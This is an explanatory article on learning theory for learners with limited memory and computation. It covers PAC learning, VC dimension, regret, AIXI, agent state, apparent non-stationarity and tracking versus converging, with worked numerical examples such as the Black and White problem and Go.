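# Learning with limited memory and computation: how it differs from idealised learning theory

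## What do standard theories of learning assume about the learner and its world?

Learning theory is the part of computer science and statistics in which researchers prove which rules a machine can find in data, how many examples it needs and how long the search takes. The best-known results assume that the examples are independent of one another, that the rule behind them never changes, that this rule is among the candidates the learner considers, and that memory and processor time are unlimited. Most theories drop one or two of these assumptions. A program that learns from a single long stream of experience, on a real computer, in a world much larger than the computer, can't rely on any of them. Research on learning with limited memory and computation is about what such a program can still achieve and how to judge it. This research borrows most of its vocabulary from the idealised theories,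 so they are the place to start.

### Learning a rule from examples

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the standard set-up with a visitor to an island who wants to tell tasty papayas from bad ones by colour and softness. The visitor tastes a sample and settles on a rule for the rest. In the mathematical version an unknown probability distribution D produces the papayas, and an unknown function f labels each one 1 (tasty) or 0 (not). The error of a rule h is the probability that it gives a wrong label to a fresh papaya x from D:

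L(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)]

The visitor cannot compute L(h), because it depends on the unknown D and f, but can easily compute the share of tasted papayas that a rule gets wrong. Choosing the rule with the smallest share is called *empirical risk minimisation*.

Without restrictions, this method can fail badly. For example, the rule "a papaya is tasty if it exactly matches one that I tasted and liked; otherwise it is bad" makes no mistakes on the sample. But if half of the island's papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, the rule calls every new papaya bad and misjudges about half of them. The usual remedy is to choose a *hypothesis class* H, the set of candidate rules, before seeing any data. For papayas, H might contain every rule of the form "tasty if colour and softness both fall within certain ranges". Each of these rules corresponds to a rectangle on a chart of colour against softness.

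Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, supplied the guarantee that the field still uses, now under the name of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class H is PAC learnable if some algorithm meets the following demand. For every distribution D and every pair of small numbers ε and δ, given enough examples, it returns a rule whose error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Both allowances are necessary. A finite sample will miss some rare kinds of papaya, hence ε, and an unlucky sample may resemble the island hardly at all, hence δ. (Valiant's own learner received only positive examples and could put questions to an oracle. The version in textbooks uses labelled examples of both kinds.)

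The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the world. The data must be i.i.d., meaning that the examples come independently from one unchanging distribution, and the test examples must come from that distribution too. The problem must also be *realisable*, meaning that some rule in H makes no errors.

For a finite class, a short argument gives the number of examples. As Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, presents it, any method that finds a rule in H consistent with the whole sample achieves the PAC guarantee with

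m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

examples, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. To see why, call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule survives one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and survives m independent ones with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this to δ or less and solving for m gives the bound. Independence enters at the step where the probabilities multiply. Realisability guarantees that a consistent rule exists.

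If each object is described by ten yes-or-no features and H is the set of conjunctions (rules such as "red, and not metal"), then H has 3^10 = 59,049 members, because each feature can appear in the rule as it is, appear negated or be left out. For an error of at most 10 per cent (ε = 0.1) with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), ln 59,049 is about 10.99 and ln 20 is about 3.00, so the bound is 140 examples. With twenty features, H grows to about 3.5 billion rules, but the bound rises only to 250. If H instead contains every possible yes-or-no function of the ten features, it has 2^1024 members and the bound is 7,128 examples. Only 1,024 different objects exist, so the learner might as well memorise the answers. The bounds for conjunctions are much smaller because H is restricted.

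Conjunctions also take little computation to learn. The learner starts with the rule that contains every feature and every negated feature, and needs only one pass through the sample, removing whatever each positive example contradicts.

### Infinite classes, and classes without the truth

The bound is useless for an infinite class, such as the papaya rectangles. For these classes, ln|H| is replaced by the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules on a line that answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it can give a single point either label, but they cannot label two points 0 and 1 in that order from left to right, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, and rectangles have VC dimension 4. Rectangles cannot label five points in every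 way because any rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point must also contain the remaining one.

In these cases the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this isn't always true. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a family of sine-wave rules with one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

A class H of rules that assign yes-or-no labels is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and empirical risk minimisation then learns it. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any sample size m, H can label some set of 2m points in every possible way. A learner that sees m examples from this set leaves at least half of the points unseen. Every labelling of the unseen points fits some rule in H, so the sample gives no information about their labels. For any algorithm, there is therefore a distribution on which some rule in H makes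 no errors, but the algorithm has at least a 1 in 7 chance of ending with an error of 1/8 or more.

Realisability is the easier assumption to give up. Two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, in which case no rule based on colour and softness is perfect. *Agnostic* PAC learning asks only that the learner come close to the best rule in its class:

L(h) ≤ (lowest error of any rule in H) + ε

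Learning requires more examples if we don't assume that H contains a perfect rule. For VC dimension d, the number grows roughly as d/ε² instead of d/ε, so at ε = 0.01 the learner needs on the order of a hundred times as many. The learner is also only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best rule in H. If that rule is wrong 40 per cent of the time, a learner that is wrong 41 per cent of the time has succeeded.

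Valiant's definition of learning requires the algorithm to finish in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy demanded. Many later treatments set this requirement aside to study only how much data is needed, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David say that they use the term "PAC learning" even where they ignore running time. Ignoring it makes a large difference because, as Servedio observes, a modest number of examples is enough to determine a good approximation to any Boolean circuit of modest size, but finding a circuit that fits those examples is often computationally hard.

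### Learning from a sequence, and learning while acting

In PAC learning, the learner sees the whole sample before it makes any predictions. In *online learning*, it predicts the answer for one case, sees the right answer, and moves on to the next. The theory makes no assumption about how the cases arise, and an opponent may even choose them. No learner can guarantee a low error rate under those conditions, so the theory measures *regret*, the learner's extra loss compared with a stated strategy, usually the best single rule in H, picked in hindsight. A learner that makes 1,300 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, where the best rule would have made 1,200, has a regret of 100, or 0.01 per round. The aim is for regret per round to shrink towards zero.

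*Reinforcement learning* adds actions that influence what the learner sees next. Its standard model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. "Markov" means that once the agent knows the current state, knowing the past doesn't help it predict the future. In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the agent can't see the state and receives only observations that depend on it. Remembering past observations can therefore be useful. For example, a card player who sees only one of four hands can use the cards already played to infer what the other players hold.

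Regret is also used here, but it compares the learner with an agent that already knows the relevant probabilities. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses which of two coins to toss. Suppose that heads gives a reward of 1, and that the coins land heads with probability 0.7 and 0.5. An agent that knew these probabilities would average 0.7 per toss. An agent that still picks the worse coin one time in ten averages 0.68, a regret of 0.02 per toss. The two probabilities are the *learning target*, which is what the agent is trying to learn. Once its regret per toss is negligible, the agent has in effect finished learning, and most of the theory treats this as the natural end point.

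*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) points to more than two decades of reinforcement learning results that bound either an agent's regret in a Markov decision process (MDP) or the number of mistakes it makes before its behaviour is close to optimal. These results do not require independent data, but they do require the transition probabilities to stay fixed. In the basic versions, the agent must also be able to revisit each relevant state often enough to learn about it. Mistakes must be reversible too. If one opening move leads to permanent reward and another to permanent loss, and nothing distinguishes them in advance, later learning cannot repair a wrong choice.

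### The ideal learner with unlimited computation

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent, AIXI, that assumes almost nothing about its environment but requires unlimited computation. The environment can be any whose behaviour a computer program could generate. It may respond to the entire history of actions and observations, it need not be an MDP with a visible state, and it may change in any way that a program can describe.

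AIXI begins with a *Bayesian mixture*. Let ν stand for one candidate environment, which assigns a probability to each sequence of observations and rewards, given the agent's actions. The mixture ξ is the weighted sum over all of them:

ξ(observations and rewards | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(observations and rewards | actions)

The weights w(ν) come from a scheme of Ray Solomonoff's that favours simplicity. Roughly, an environment whose shortest program is K bits long gets the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that the environment gave to what happened, then rescales the results. Suppose one program of 10 bits treats a stream of zeros and ones as fair coin tosses, and another of 13 bits predicts the stream perfectly. The odds start at 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter program, and each correct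 prediction doubles the relative weight of the longer one. The odds are even after three observations, and 128 to 1 in favour of the longer program after ten.

AIXI plans before each action by calculating the expected total reward under the mixture for every possible way of behaving from then on. It then takes the first step of the best plan. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because its plans already count the later reward that useful information is expected to bring. It explores when that expected gain is larger than the reward it gives up to get the information.

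*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. AIXI may also never learn to act optimally. The weights depend on the choice of a reference programming language, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts results by Jan Leike, Hutter and Laurent Orseau in which a bad choice leaves AIXI permanently short of optimal behaviour, even with unlimited computation.

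No program can compute Solomonoff's weights exactly, and none can compute AIXI. Hutter offers a reduced version of AIXI that considers only programs of at most l bits and t steps, and matches or beats every other agent within those limits. Its running time is on the order of t · 2^l. Even for 100-bit programs, which are too short to express much, that is about 10^30 times t.

AIXI also stands outside the world it learns about. It receives observations through one channel, sends actions through another, and has more computing power than any environment it considers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and compares them to someone playing a video game, who can hold the entire game in mind and never appears in it. A robot, by contrast, is a physical part of its environment and smaller than it, so it cannot hold an accurate model of the whole environment.

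### The assumptions side by side

The table compares these theories with the situation of a *bounded learner*, which has fixed limits on memory, computation per step, or both. The last column describes such a learner in a world much larger than itself. In a small enough world, a bounded learner may satisfy every assumption in the PAC column.

| | PAC learning | Online learning | Reinforcement learning in MDPs | AIXI | Bounded learner in a large world |
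|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | Examples are independent | Not assumed | Not assumed; the next state depends on the current state and action | Not assumed; anything may depend on the whole history | Data depend on the past and on the learner's own actions |
| **Stability** | One distribution for training and testing | Not assumed, but the comparison rule is usually fixed | Fixed transition and reward rules | A fixed program, which can generate changing behaviour | Even fixed rules can look changeable to it |
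| **Realisability** | Required; the agnostic version drops it | Not required; regret is relative to the class | The world is an MDP of the assumed form | The true environment is computable and therefore in the mixture | The full truth is usually too large to be a hypothesis |
| **Computation** | Polynomial time in the 1984 definition; often ignored since | Outside the definition of regret | Often polynomial in the number of states | Unlimited | Fixed memory, fixed operations per step, or both |
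| **Agent and environment** | The learner has no effect on the examples | Separate; an opponent may react to predictions | Separate, with a fixed interface | Separate, with a fixed interface | The learner is a small part of the world |

These theories do account for some of the limits of real learners. The PAC definition included polynomial running time from the start, online learning handles data of any kind, and researchers in reinforcement learning routinely count the samples a learner needs. But a theory that relaxes one assumption tends to rely more heavily on another. A standard online method keeps a separate weight for every rule in H and updates all of them in each round, which means 3.5 billion weights for the conjunctions over twenty features. Efficient MDP algorithms are fast because they assume a visible state and a manageable number of states. AIXI allows nearly any world but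 requires infinite computation. The case where all the limits apply at once remains open.

### Agent state

The theories above mostly describe the environment in detail and the inside of the learner only briefly. Abel and colleagues do the opposite. They start from the premise that a finite computer cannot store a history that grows forever, so an agent has to act on a summary of it, called the *agent state*. The agent state covers everything inside the agent that can change over time, including learned parameters and stored memories.

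The agent cannot rebuild its summary from the full history at each step either, since it no longer has the full history. It has to work from the old summary. In their definition a bounded agent has a finite set of possible states, a starting state, a policy π that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an update rule u:

new state = u(old state, last action, new observation)

The agent learns only through u. In a neural network that forecasts electricity prices, for instance, the state contains the network's weights, the latest inputs and any stored past examples, and one application of u includes a training step. Abel and colleagues note that the definition covers systems as elaborate as DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, and MuZero, which learned chess and Go. An unbounded agent such as AIXI is the special case in which the state is the whole history.

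Requiring memory to be finite is a weak restriction on its own. A billion parameters of 16 bits each allow 2 to the power of 16 billion states, and the definition does not limit how long u takes to compute. Kumar and colleagues therefore also limit computation per time step, and they let the update involve chance. Finite memory does rule out some simple calculations. To know the average of all past tosses of a coin, an agent needs the number of heads, which can take t + 1 values after t tosses. Storing that number takes 20 bits for a million tosses, and no fixed number of bits is enough for an unlimited number of tosses. The agent in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) was designed in response to bounded memory, but it keeps a clock and a count of how often it has tried each action in each situation, so strictly speaking its memory also grows without limit, though very slowly.

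An agent with 20 bits of memory has about a million possible states, but there are about two million possible sequences of 21 yes-or-no observations. So even if the agent's actions are the same throughout, at least two different histories must leave it in the same state, and it will respond identically to both from then on. This does no harm if the future depends only on the last few observations and the state preserves them, but if the future depends on differences the state has lost, the agent gets less reward than it could have with its full history. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) notes that this can happen to any policy that works from a bounded summary.

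## Why can a fixed world look as if it were changing?

When an agent's memory represents two histories with the same state but they lead to different futures, the agent sees different outcomes follow that state at different times. The difference may come from something the agent never saw or something it has forgotten. If the agent assumes its state includes everything relevant, it will conclude that the world's rules have changed.

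Suppose that turning a shower tap changes the water temperature three seconds later. Someone who remembers the last three seconds of tap movements can predict the temperature from a fixed rule. Someone who knows only the tap's current position will find that the same position sometimes gives hot water and sometimes cold. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents that face such delays. The process looks non-stationary to an agent that keeps no record of its recent actions, even though the underlying process is stationary.

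### How predictions drift under fixed rules

For example, a machine might toss one of two coins out of sight and display the result. Coin A lands heads 90 per cent of the time and coin B 10 per cent. Before each toss the machine swaps coins with probability 0.01. These three numbers never change, and the observer knows all of them.

The observer starts with no idea which coin is in use, so the forecast for heads is 0.5. The first toss is heads. Bayes' rule raises the probability of coin A to 0.9, the chance of a swap lowers it to 0.892, and the next forecast is 0.892 × 0.9 + 0.108 × 0.1, or about 0.81. Two more heads raise the forecast to 0.88 and then 0.89. If three tails follow, it falls to 0.81, 0.48 and 0.18. The best prediction has swung from heads to tails because the observer has revised its estimate of which coin is in use, without learning anything new about how the machine works.

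Even an observer with perfect memory has to revise these forecasts forever, because the coin is hidden. Limited memory can also force a learner to keep revising its forecasts, even when nothing is hidden. In their monograph on continual learning, Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that forecasts electricity prices in a world with two seasons, each with its own fixed pattern. A large neural network that receives the season as an input learns both patterns and stops changing. A small network that can hold only one pattern does better to relearn each season's pattern when that season arrives. Kumar and colleagues compare the small network to a person who has to work out the same tax form again every year.

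### Rewriting change as a hidden variable

The coin machine has two correct descriptions. In one, the probability of heads changes from time to time. In the other, only a hidden variable changes, the coin in use, and it follows fixed rules. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) finds both descriptions in the research literature and treats them as complementary. The first is closer to how the agent experiences the problem, while the second makes it easier to analyse whether learning converges. The paper adds that the second seems realistic for people, who live in a huge world among many others whose behaviour keeps changing for reasons that may be unknown.

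Choi, Yeung and Zhang formalised the second description as the *hidden-mode Markov decision process*. The environment has a small number of modes, each an ordinary MDP, and switches between them at random with fixed probabilities. This model is a special case of a POMDP, with the mode as the hidden part of the state.

The rewriting also works when changes follow no such pattern. Even if the rules are different at every time, one can include the time in the state. A single fixed rule then covers every case: in state s at time t, the rules for time t apply. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) notes more generally that any source of non-stationarity can be put into an unobserved state, which leaves a stationary POMDP.

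This alone does not make learning easier. Each clock reading occurs only once, so the agent cannot apply what it learns at one time to another unless something connects them. The same paper therefore adds an assumption about how a policy's performance changes from one episode to the next. Hidden modes are useful for a similar reason, because when a mode returns, the agent can reuse what it learned before.

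Even then, the problem can be hard. Choi, Zhang and Yeung (2001), in *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems*, report that treating such a problem as a general POMDP is less efficient than using its special structure. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) cites a proof that solving hidden-mode problems is PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It also points out that the model is a poor fit for a world with other learners, because the mode would have to specify what all of them are doing. With ten other agents and five possible strategies each, there are almost ten million modes, and the mode may change whenever any agent learns something.

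Some of the confusion comes from the word "stationary". In time-series analysis, a process is stationary if the probability of any sequence of results doesn't depend on when the sequence occurs. In reinforcement learning, the word usually means that the environment is fixed, so a given policy always performs equally well. If the coin machine is equally likely to start with either coin, its output is stationary in the time-series sense, because any given run of ten results is as probable next year as today. But someone who counts the probability of heads as part of the rules will say that the rules change about once every hundred tosses.

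Whether a world counts as non-stationary therefore depends partly on the observer and on where the observer draws the line between the rules and the state. But whether the machine swaps coins is a fact about the machine, and enough tosses will reveal it.

If missing state causes some of the apparent change, then better memory should remove some of it. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated world where an agent gathers mushrooms on a grid that wraps around at the edges, and sees only a small window around itself. In some versions, the value of the mushrooms also changes on a schedule that the agent cannot see, which Tang and colleagues count as another form of partial observability. Many researchers treat such problems mainly as a matter of keeping a neural network able to learn. Remedies of that kind helped somewhat, but a memory of past observations helped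 most. Even the agents with memory did worse than the search methods used for comparison.

### A definition relative to the agent

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, build the observer into the definition. Let X be the sequence of observations and U(t) the agent state at time t. The environment is non-stationary with respect to the agent if

limsup I(X(t+1) ; X(t+2), X(t+3), … | U(t)) > 0

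Here I is *mutual information*, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the bar means "given what the agent state already contains". The limsup is above zero if this quantity keeps returning to some positive level, however long the agent has been running. New observations then never stop providing information about the future that the agent state doesn't already contain.

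A coin lands heads with probability either 0.3 or 0.7, each equally likely beforehand. An agent that remembers every toss soon learns which it is, and the information it gains from one more toss shrinks toward zero. An agent with no memory gains 0.119 bits of information about the coin from every toss, from the first to the millionth. In this sense, the coin is non-stationary with respect to the second agent but not the first.

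The paper focuses mainly on worlds like this one, the clearest cases of apparent non-stationarity, where the quantity vanishes for an agent with unlimited memory but not for a bounded one. It contrasts them with common test problems such as Permuted MNIST, in which an agent classifies images of handwritten digits. Each new task there scrambles the pixels in a new way, so even an agent that has forgotten nothing has something new to learn.

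The simulated example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. The rule never changes, and given a long enough row it can carry out any computation. In the experiments, the row had 32 cells joined in a ring, of which the agent saw 16. The hidden cells can affect only the two visible cells at the edges after one step, but all 16 after eight. The agents had to predict between 1 and 16 steps ahead, and the problem became more non-stationary the further ahead they had to predict.

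The definition is broader than the everyday meaning of change because its formula does not distinguish new information about the rules from new information about the current state. In a sequence where each bit differs from the one before with a known probability of 0.9, there is nothing left to learn about the rule, but each new bit still adds roughly 0.21 bits of information about the next one. The sequence therefore counts as non-stationary even for an agent with unlimited memory.

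Non-stationarity in this sense also does not mean that an agent should keep changing. Kumar and colleagues note that if all parts of the history are equally informative, an agent whose memory is full gains nothing by replacing old information with new. An agent that can store only one toss of the unknown coin may as well keep the first. When an agent benefits from continuing to adjust, or *tracking*, is a separate question.

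### A learner with one bit of memory

The monograph by Kumar and colleagues gives a small example in which limited memory causes a permanent loss. The environment produces a sequence of bits, each of which differs from the previous one with a fixed but unknown probability p. The agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. Suppose p is 0.9 with probability 0.6, and 0.1 otherwise.

A learner without limits can count how often the bits flip and soon learn p, the probability of a flip. It then predicts a flip every time if p is 0.9, or a repeat every time if p is 0.1, and is right 90 per cent of the time in either case.

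If the agent has one bit of memory and uses it to store the latest observation, it cannot keep any estimate of p and has to rely on the odds it started with. The average flip probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so it does best by always predicting a flip. It is then right 90 per cent of the time if p is 0.9 and 10 per cent if p is 0.1, or 58 per cent on average. More experience does not help, so its regret against the unlimited learner stays at 0.32 per step.

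A short calculation shows that an agent with this capacity can do better than storing the last bit, which the monograph calls the optimal solution. The better agent stores its next prediction. After each observation, it sets the stored bit to 0 if the old bit and the new observation are both 1, and to 1 otherwise. After a 0, this agent always predicts 1. During a run of 1s, it predicts 0 after the first, 1 after the second, 0 after the third, and so on.

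Half of all observations are 0s, and after these the agent is right with probability p. Among the 1s, a share 1/(2 − p) stand in an odd position in their run, where the agent predicts a flip and is right with probability p. The rest stand in an even position, where it predicts a repeat and is right with probability 1 − p. Its overall accuracy is therefore

p/2 + [p + (1 − p)²] / [2(2 − p)]

This comes to 86.4 per cent when p is 0.9 and 28.9 per cent when p is 0.1, an average of 63.4 per cent. The rule loses a little accuracy in the more likely world and gains much more in the other, because long runs of 1s are common when p is low, and the rule is right about half the time during those runs.

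The main conclusion, that no one-bit agent can match the unlimited learner in both worlds, still holds after the correction. To be right 90 per cent of the time when p is 0.9, an agent must almost always predict the opposite of the last bit. Storing that bit uses its whole memory, so it will also predict flips when p is 0.1.

A second bit helps a great deal, because the agent can then store both the last observation and whether it was a flip. It predicts another flip after a flip and another repeat after a repeat. It is right whenever two steps in a row are both flips or both repeats, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in either world. The agent never settles on a value of p and instead makes a new guess at every step from the latest evidence, even though p never changes.

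Kumar and colleagues distinguish the learners by what each is trying to learn. The unlimited learner has a fixed target, p. The agent that stores the last bit is best understood as learning a new target at every step, the current observation. On this view, non-stationarity is a feature of the agent's behaviour.

### What the agent has lost and what it fails to work out

An agent may predict badly because its state lacks the necessary information, or because it makes poor use of the information it has. The monograph separates these two causes exactly for agents that state probabilities and whose score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome.

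Let Y be the next outcome, H the full history and U the agent state. There are three forecasts to compare. P* is the best forecast from the full history, P̃ is the best forecast from the agent state, and P is the forecast that the agent makes. The distance KL(P* ‖ P), known as the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average score lost by using P when P* is correct. On average over histories,

KL(P* ‖ P) = KL(P* ‖ P̃) + KL(P̃ ‖ P)

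The left side is the total prediction error. The first term on the right is the *informational error*, and the second is the *inferential error*. The two terms add up exactly to the total because P̃ is the average of P* over the histories that lead to the same agent state. The informational error equals I(Y ; H | U), the information about the next outcome that the history contains but the agent state does not.

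The table illustrates this with numbers for the bit-flipping agents. It assumes each agent makes the best use of its state, so all of its error is informational. The useful information is I(Y ; U), the amount of information the state provides about the next bit.

| What the state holds | Correct predictions | Useful information (bits) | Informational error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last observation | 58% | 0.02 | 0.51 |
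| The improved one-bit rule | 63.4% | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| The last observation and whether it was a flip | 82% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| The full history | 90% | 0.53 | 0 |

Kumar and colleagues prove that the useful information can never exceed the information content of the state, so information capacity limits performance. An agent can fall far below that limit. In the table, storing the last observation uses one bit of memory but yields only a fiftieth of a bit of useful information. The improved rule yields three times as much from the same memory.

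The agent that stores the last observation makes an inferential error if it gives every flip a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.58. Its state is the same as before, but it loses a further 0.50 bits per step, which almost doubles its total error. More memory would not correct this mistake, because the agent already has the information it needs for a better forecast but calculates the forecast incorrectly.

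### When a pattern looks like chance

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) observes that what a machine cannot see may look like change (non-stationarity), as when a pump gradually becomes less efficient, but it may also look like noise, as when a sensor wears out, or like pure chance.

*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) studies the last of these. One of its examples is the pattern 1010111011101110 repeated forever, which contains no randomness. But an observer who records only how often each symbol occurs finds that 11 out of 16 are 1s, and will treat the sequence as tosses of a biased coin with 0.90 bits of uncertainty per symbol. To be sure of their place in the pattern, the observer needs to see a block of 12 symbols, after which they can predict every symbol.

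In another example, two fair coin tosses are followed by a third bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then the process repeats. Each third bit is fully determined by the two before it, so the true uncertainty is 2/3 of a bit per symbol. An observer who looks only at single bits or neighbouring pairs cannot distinguish them from fair coin tosses, with 1 bit of uncertainty each. Using the last two bits to predict the next reduces the uncertainty to 0.92 bits, and using longer records brings it gradually closer to 2/3.

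The size of the effect depends on the *excess entropy* E, the amount of information that the past of a sequence carries about its future. E is 4 bits for the 16-symbol pattern and 2 bits for the coin tosses with a check bit. Suppose an observer estimates the randomness per symbol by measuring the uncertainty of blocks of L symbols and dividing by L, which amounts to ignoring the memory in the sequence. Once the blocks are long enough to reveal the observer's place in the pattern, the estimate is too high by E/L. With blocks of 12, the 16-symbol pattern appears to have a third of a bit of randomness per symbol, although it has none. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Synchronizing to the Environment*, call E the "cost of amnesia" because an observer who suddenly loses track of the sequence will find it more random by a total of E bits.

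They also describe the opposite mistake, in which an observer assumes that a sequence has more memory than the data have yet revealed, and so finds it more predictable than it is. Suppose an observer studies only pairs of bits from the sequence with the check bit, and attributes the full 2 bits of excess entropy to them. Pairs have 2 bits of uncertainty, so none is left to attribute to chance, and the observer concludes that the sequence is perfectly predictable.

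Whether hidden structure looks like change or like chance depends on how long it persists and how much the observer remembers. An observer of the coin machine who keeps only a running total will find that about half of all tosses are heads, as with a fair coin. An observer who compares the last twenty tosses with the twenty before will find that the coin seems to change now and then. If the machine swaps coins with probability 0.5 instead of 0.01, the coin used for one toss gives no information about the coin used for the next, and no observer can distinguish the results from tosses of a fair coin, however much they remember.

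Structure can also look like chance to an observer who has all the relevant data. Crutchfield and Feldman list as one source of apparent randomness a system so complicated that predicting it takes more calculation than the observer can carry out. If an agent could see all 32 cells of the Rule 110 row, it would have enough information to determine every future row. But if it didn't have time to apply the rule a thousand times, it would still have to guess the thousandth row, and all of its error would be inferential. Similarly, the digits of pi are fixed but look random to anyone who cannot compute them in time.

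## When should a learner keep adapting instead of settling on one answer?

A learner *converges* if its answer moves less and less as data accumulate, and *tracks* if recent data always keep enough weight to move the answer. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that tracking can do better than converging even in a fixed world, where the best answer is also fixed. It showed this first on a small prediction task called the Black and White problem and then on the board game Go.

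### The Black and White problem

Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, studies the task in detail under the name "Half-Moon World". An agent wanders around a ring of twenty places, ten black ones followed by ten white ones. At each time step it either moves to a neighbouring place, left or right with equal probability, or stays where it is and looks at the colour. Its task is to forecast the probability that a look would show black. It cannot see which place it is in, and it has a single number, w, in which to store what it learns. The forecast is

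y = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

so w = 0 gives a forecast of 0.5 and a large positive w gives a forecast close to 1. After each look the agent updates w:

new w = w + α(s − y)

Here s is 1 for black and 0 for white, and α is the *step size*. The loss on a look is minus the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of the colour seen.

With a step size of 4 and w starting at 0, one look at black raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.92. If the next look shows white, the forecast drops to 0.23. A converging learner shrinks its step size over time and settles on a forecast of 0.5, because half of the ring is black. Its loss is then 0.69 per look, the lowest average of any fixed forecast.

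The table compares this with the tracking results in Koop's thesis. The last column is calculated for a different kind of learner, which stores the last colour it saw and gives that colour a fixed, well-chosen probability.

| Share of time steps spent looking | Loss of the converged forecast | Loss when tracking, best step size tested | Loss of a fixed rule that uses the last colour |
|---|---|---|---|
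| 80% | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Tracking works here because what the agent sees now resembles what it will see shortly, a property Koop calls *temporal coherence*. If the agent looks on half of its time steps, two successive looks show different colours only about 6 per cent of the time. When it looks less often, it wanders further between looks, so the last look is less useful for predicting the next.

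Tracking beats every converging learner that has to give the same forecast everywhere, but the last column shows that a fixed rule does as well or slightly better once the agent can store one bit about the recent past. The tracking agent in effect uses w as a short-term memory. Its advantage over the fixed rule is that nobody has to work out beforehand which part of the past to store.

A step size can also be too large. At α = 32, seeing black once raises w from 0 to 16, and the forecast probability of white falls to about one in nine million. The next white produces a loss of 16. Since the colour changes on about 6 per cent of looks, the average loss is roughly 0.9, which is worse than never adapting. Koop also tried letting w decay towards zero between looks, so that old evidence faded. This helped most when looks were rare.

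### Learning the step size

The best step size among those tested was 8 when the agent looked on 80 per cent of time steps and 4 when it looked on half of them. An agent that doesn't know how coherent its world is can adjust the step size as it goes. Koop used an algorithm of Richard Sutton's from 1992, incremental delta-bar-delta (IDBD), which writes the step size as α = e^β and changes β after every look:

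new β = β + μ(s − y)h

Here μ is a small fixed number, and h is a running estimate of how much larger w would be now if β had been slightly larger all along. β increases if a larger step size would have moved w in the direction that reduces the latest error. In practice, a run of errors in the same direction raises the step size, and errors that keep alternating lower it.

Koop tested an algorithm that adapts the step size, starting it at values from 0.1 to 10, with the agent looking half the time. After a million looks, the step size was between 4.7 and 4.9 in every run. A manual search found that the best fixed value was between 4.25 and 5.5. Over the first 2,500 looks, the algorithm did no better than a well-chosen fixed step size, but it reduced the loss for nearly every other starting value. A step size fixed at 32 had almost three times the loss of an adaptive one that started at 32.

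Koop then replaced the colours with independent fair coin tosses, for which the best forecast is always 0.5. Adapting the step size now helped only when the starting value was very bad. With a fixed answer, the step size mainly affects how soon the learner reaches it, but when the learner has to track, it affects every forecast. Sutton and colleagues therefore describe the long-term effect as dramatic for tracking and small for a fixed answer, and they suggest tracking problems as a way to test methods that learn how to learn. Such tests usually need a researcher to assemble a long series of related tasks, whereas an agent on the ring meets a new task each time it crosses into the other colour.

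### Adapting to a single game of Go

RLGO, a Go program by David Silver, evaluates a position by the small patterns of stones in it. Each pattern has a weight, and the program adds up the weights and converts the sum to a probability of winning. Go has far too many positions for any set of weights to evaluate them all correctly.

On a 5 × 5 board, Koop compared two ways of setting the weights. The converging version played 250,000 games against itself and then kept its weights fixed. The tracking version began each game with small random weights, and before every move it played 10,000 practice games against itself from the current position. In one of Koop's example positions, the converging version plays in the centre, which is usually the best move. But in that position only a move near the corner saves Black's stones, and the tracking version finds it.

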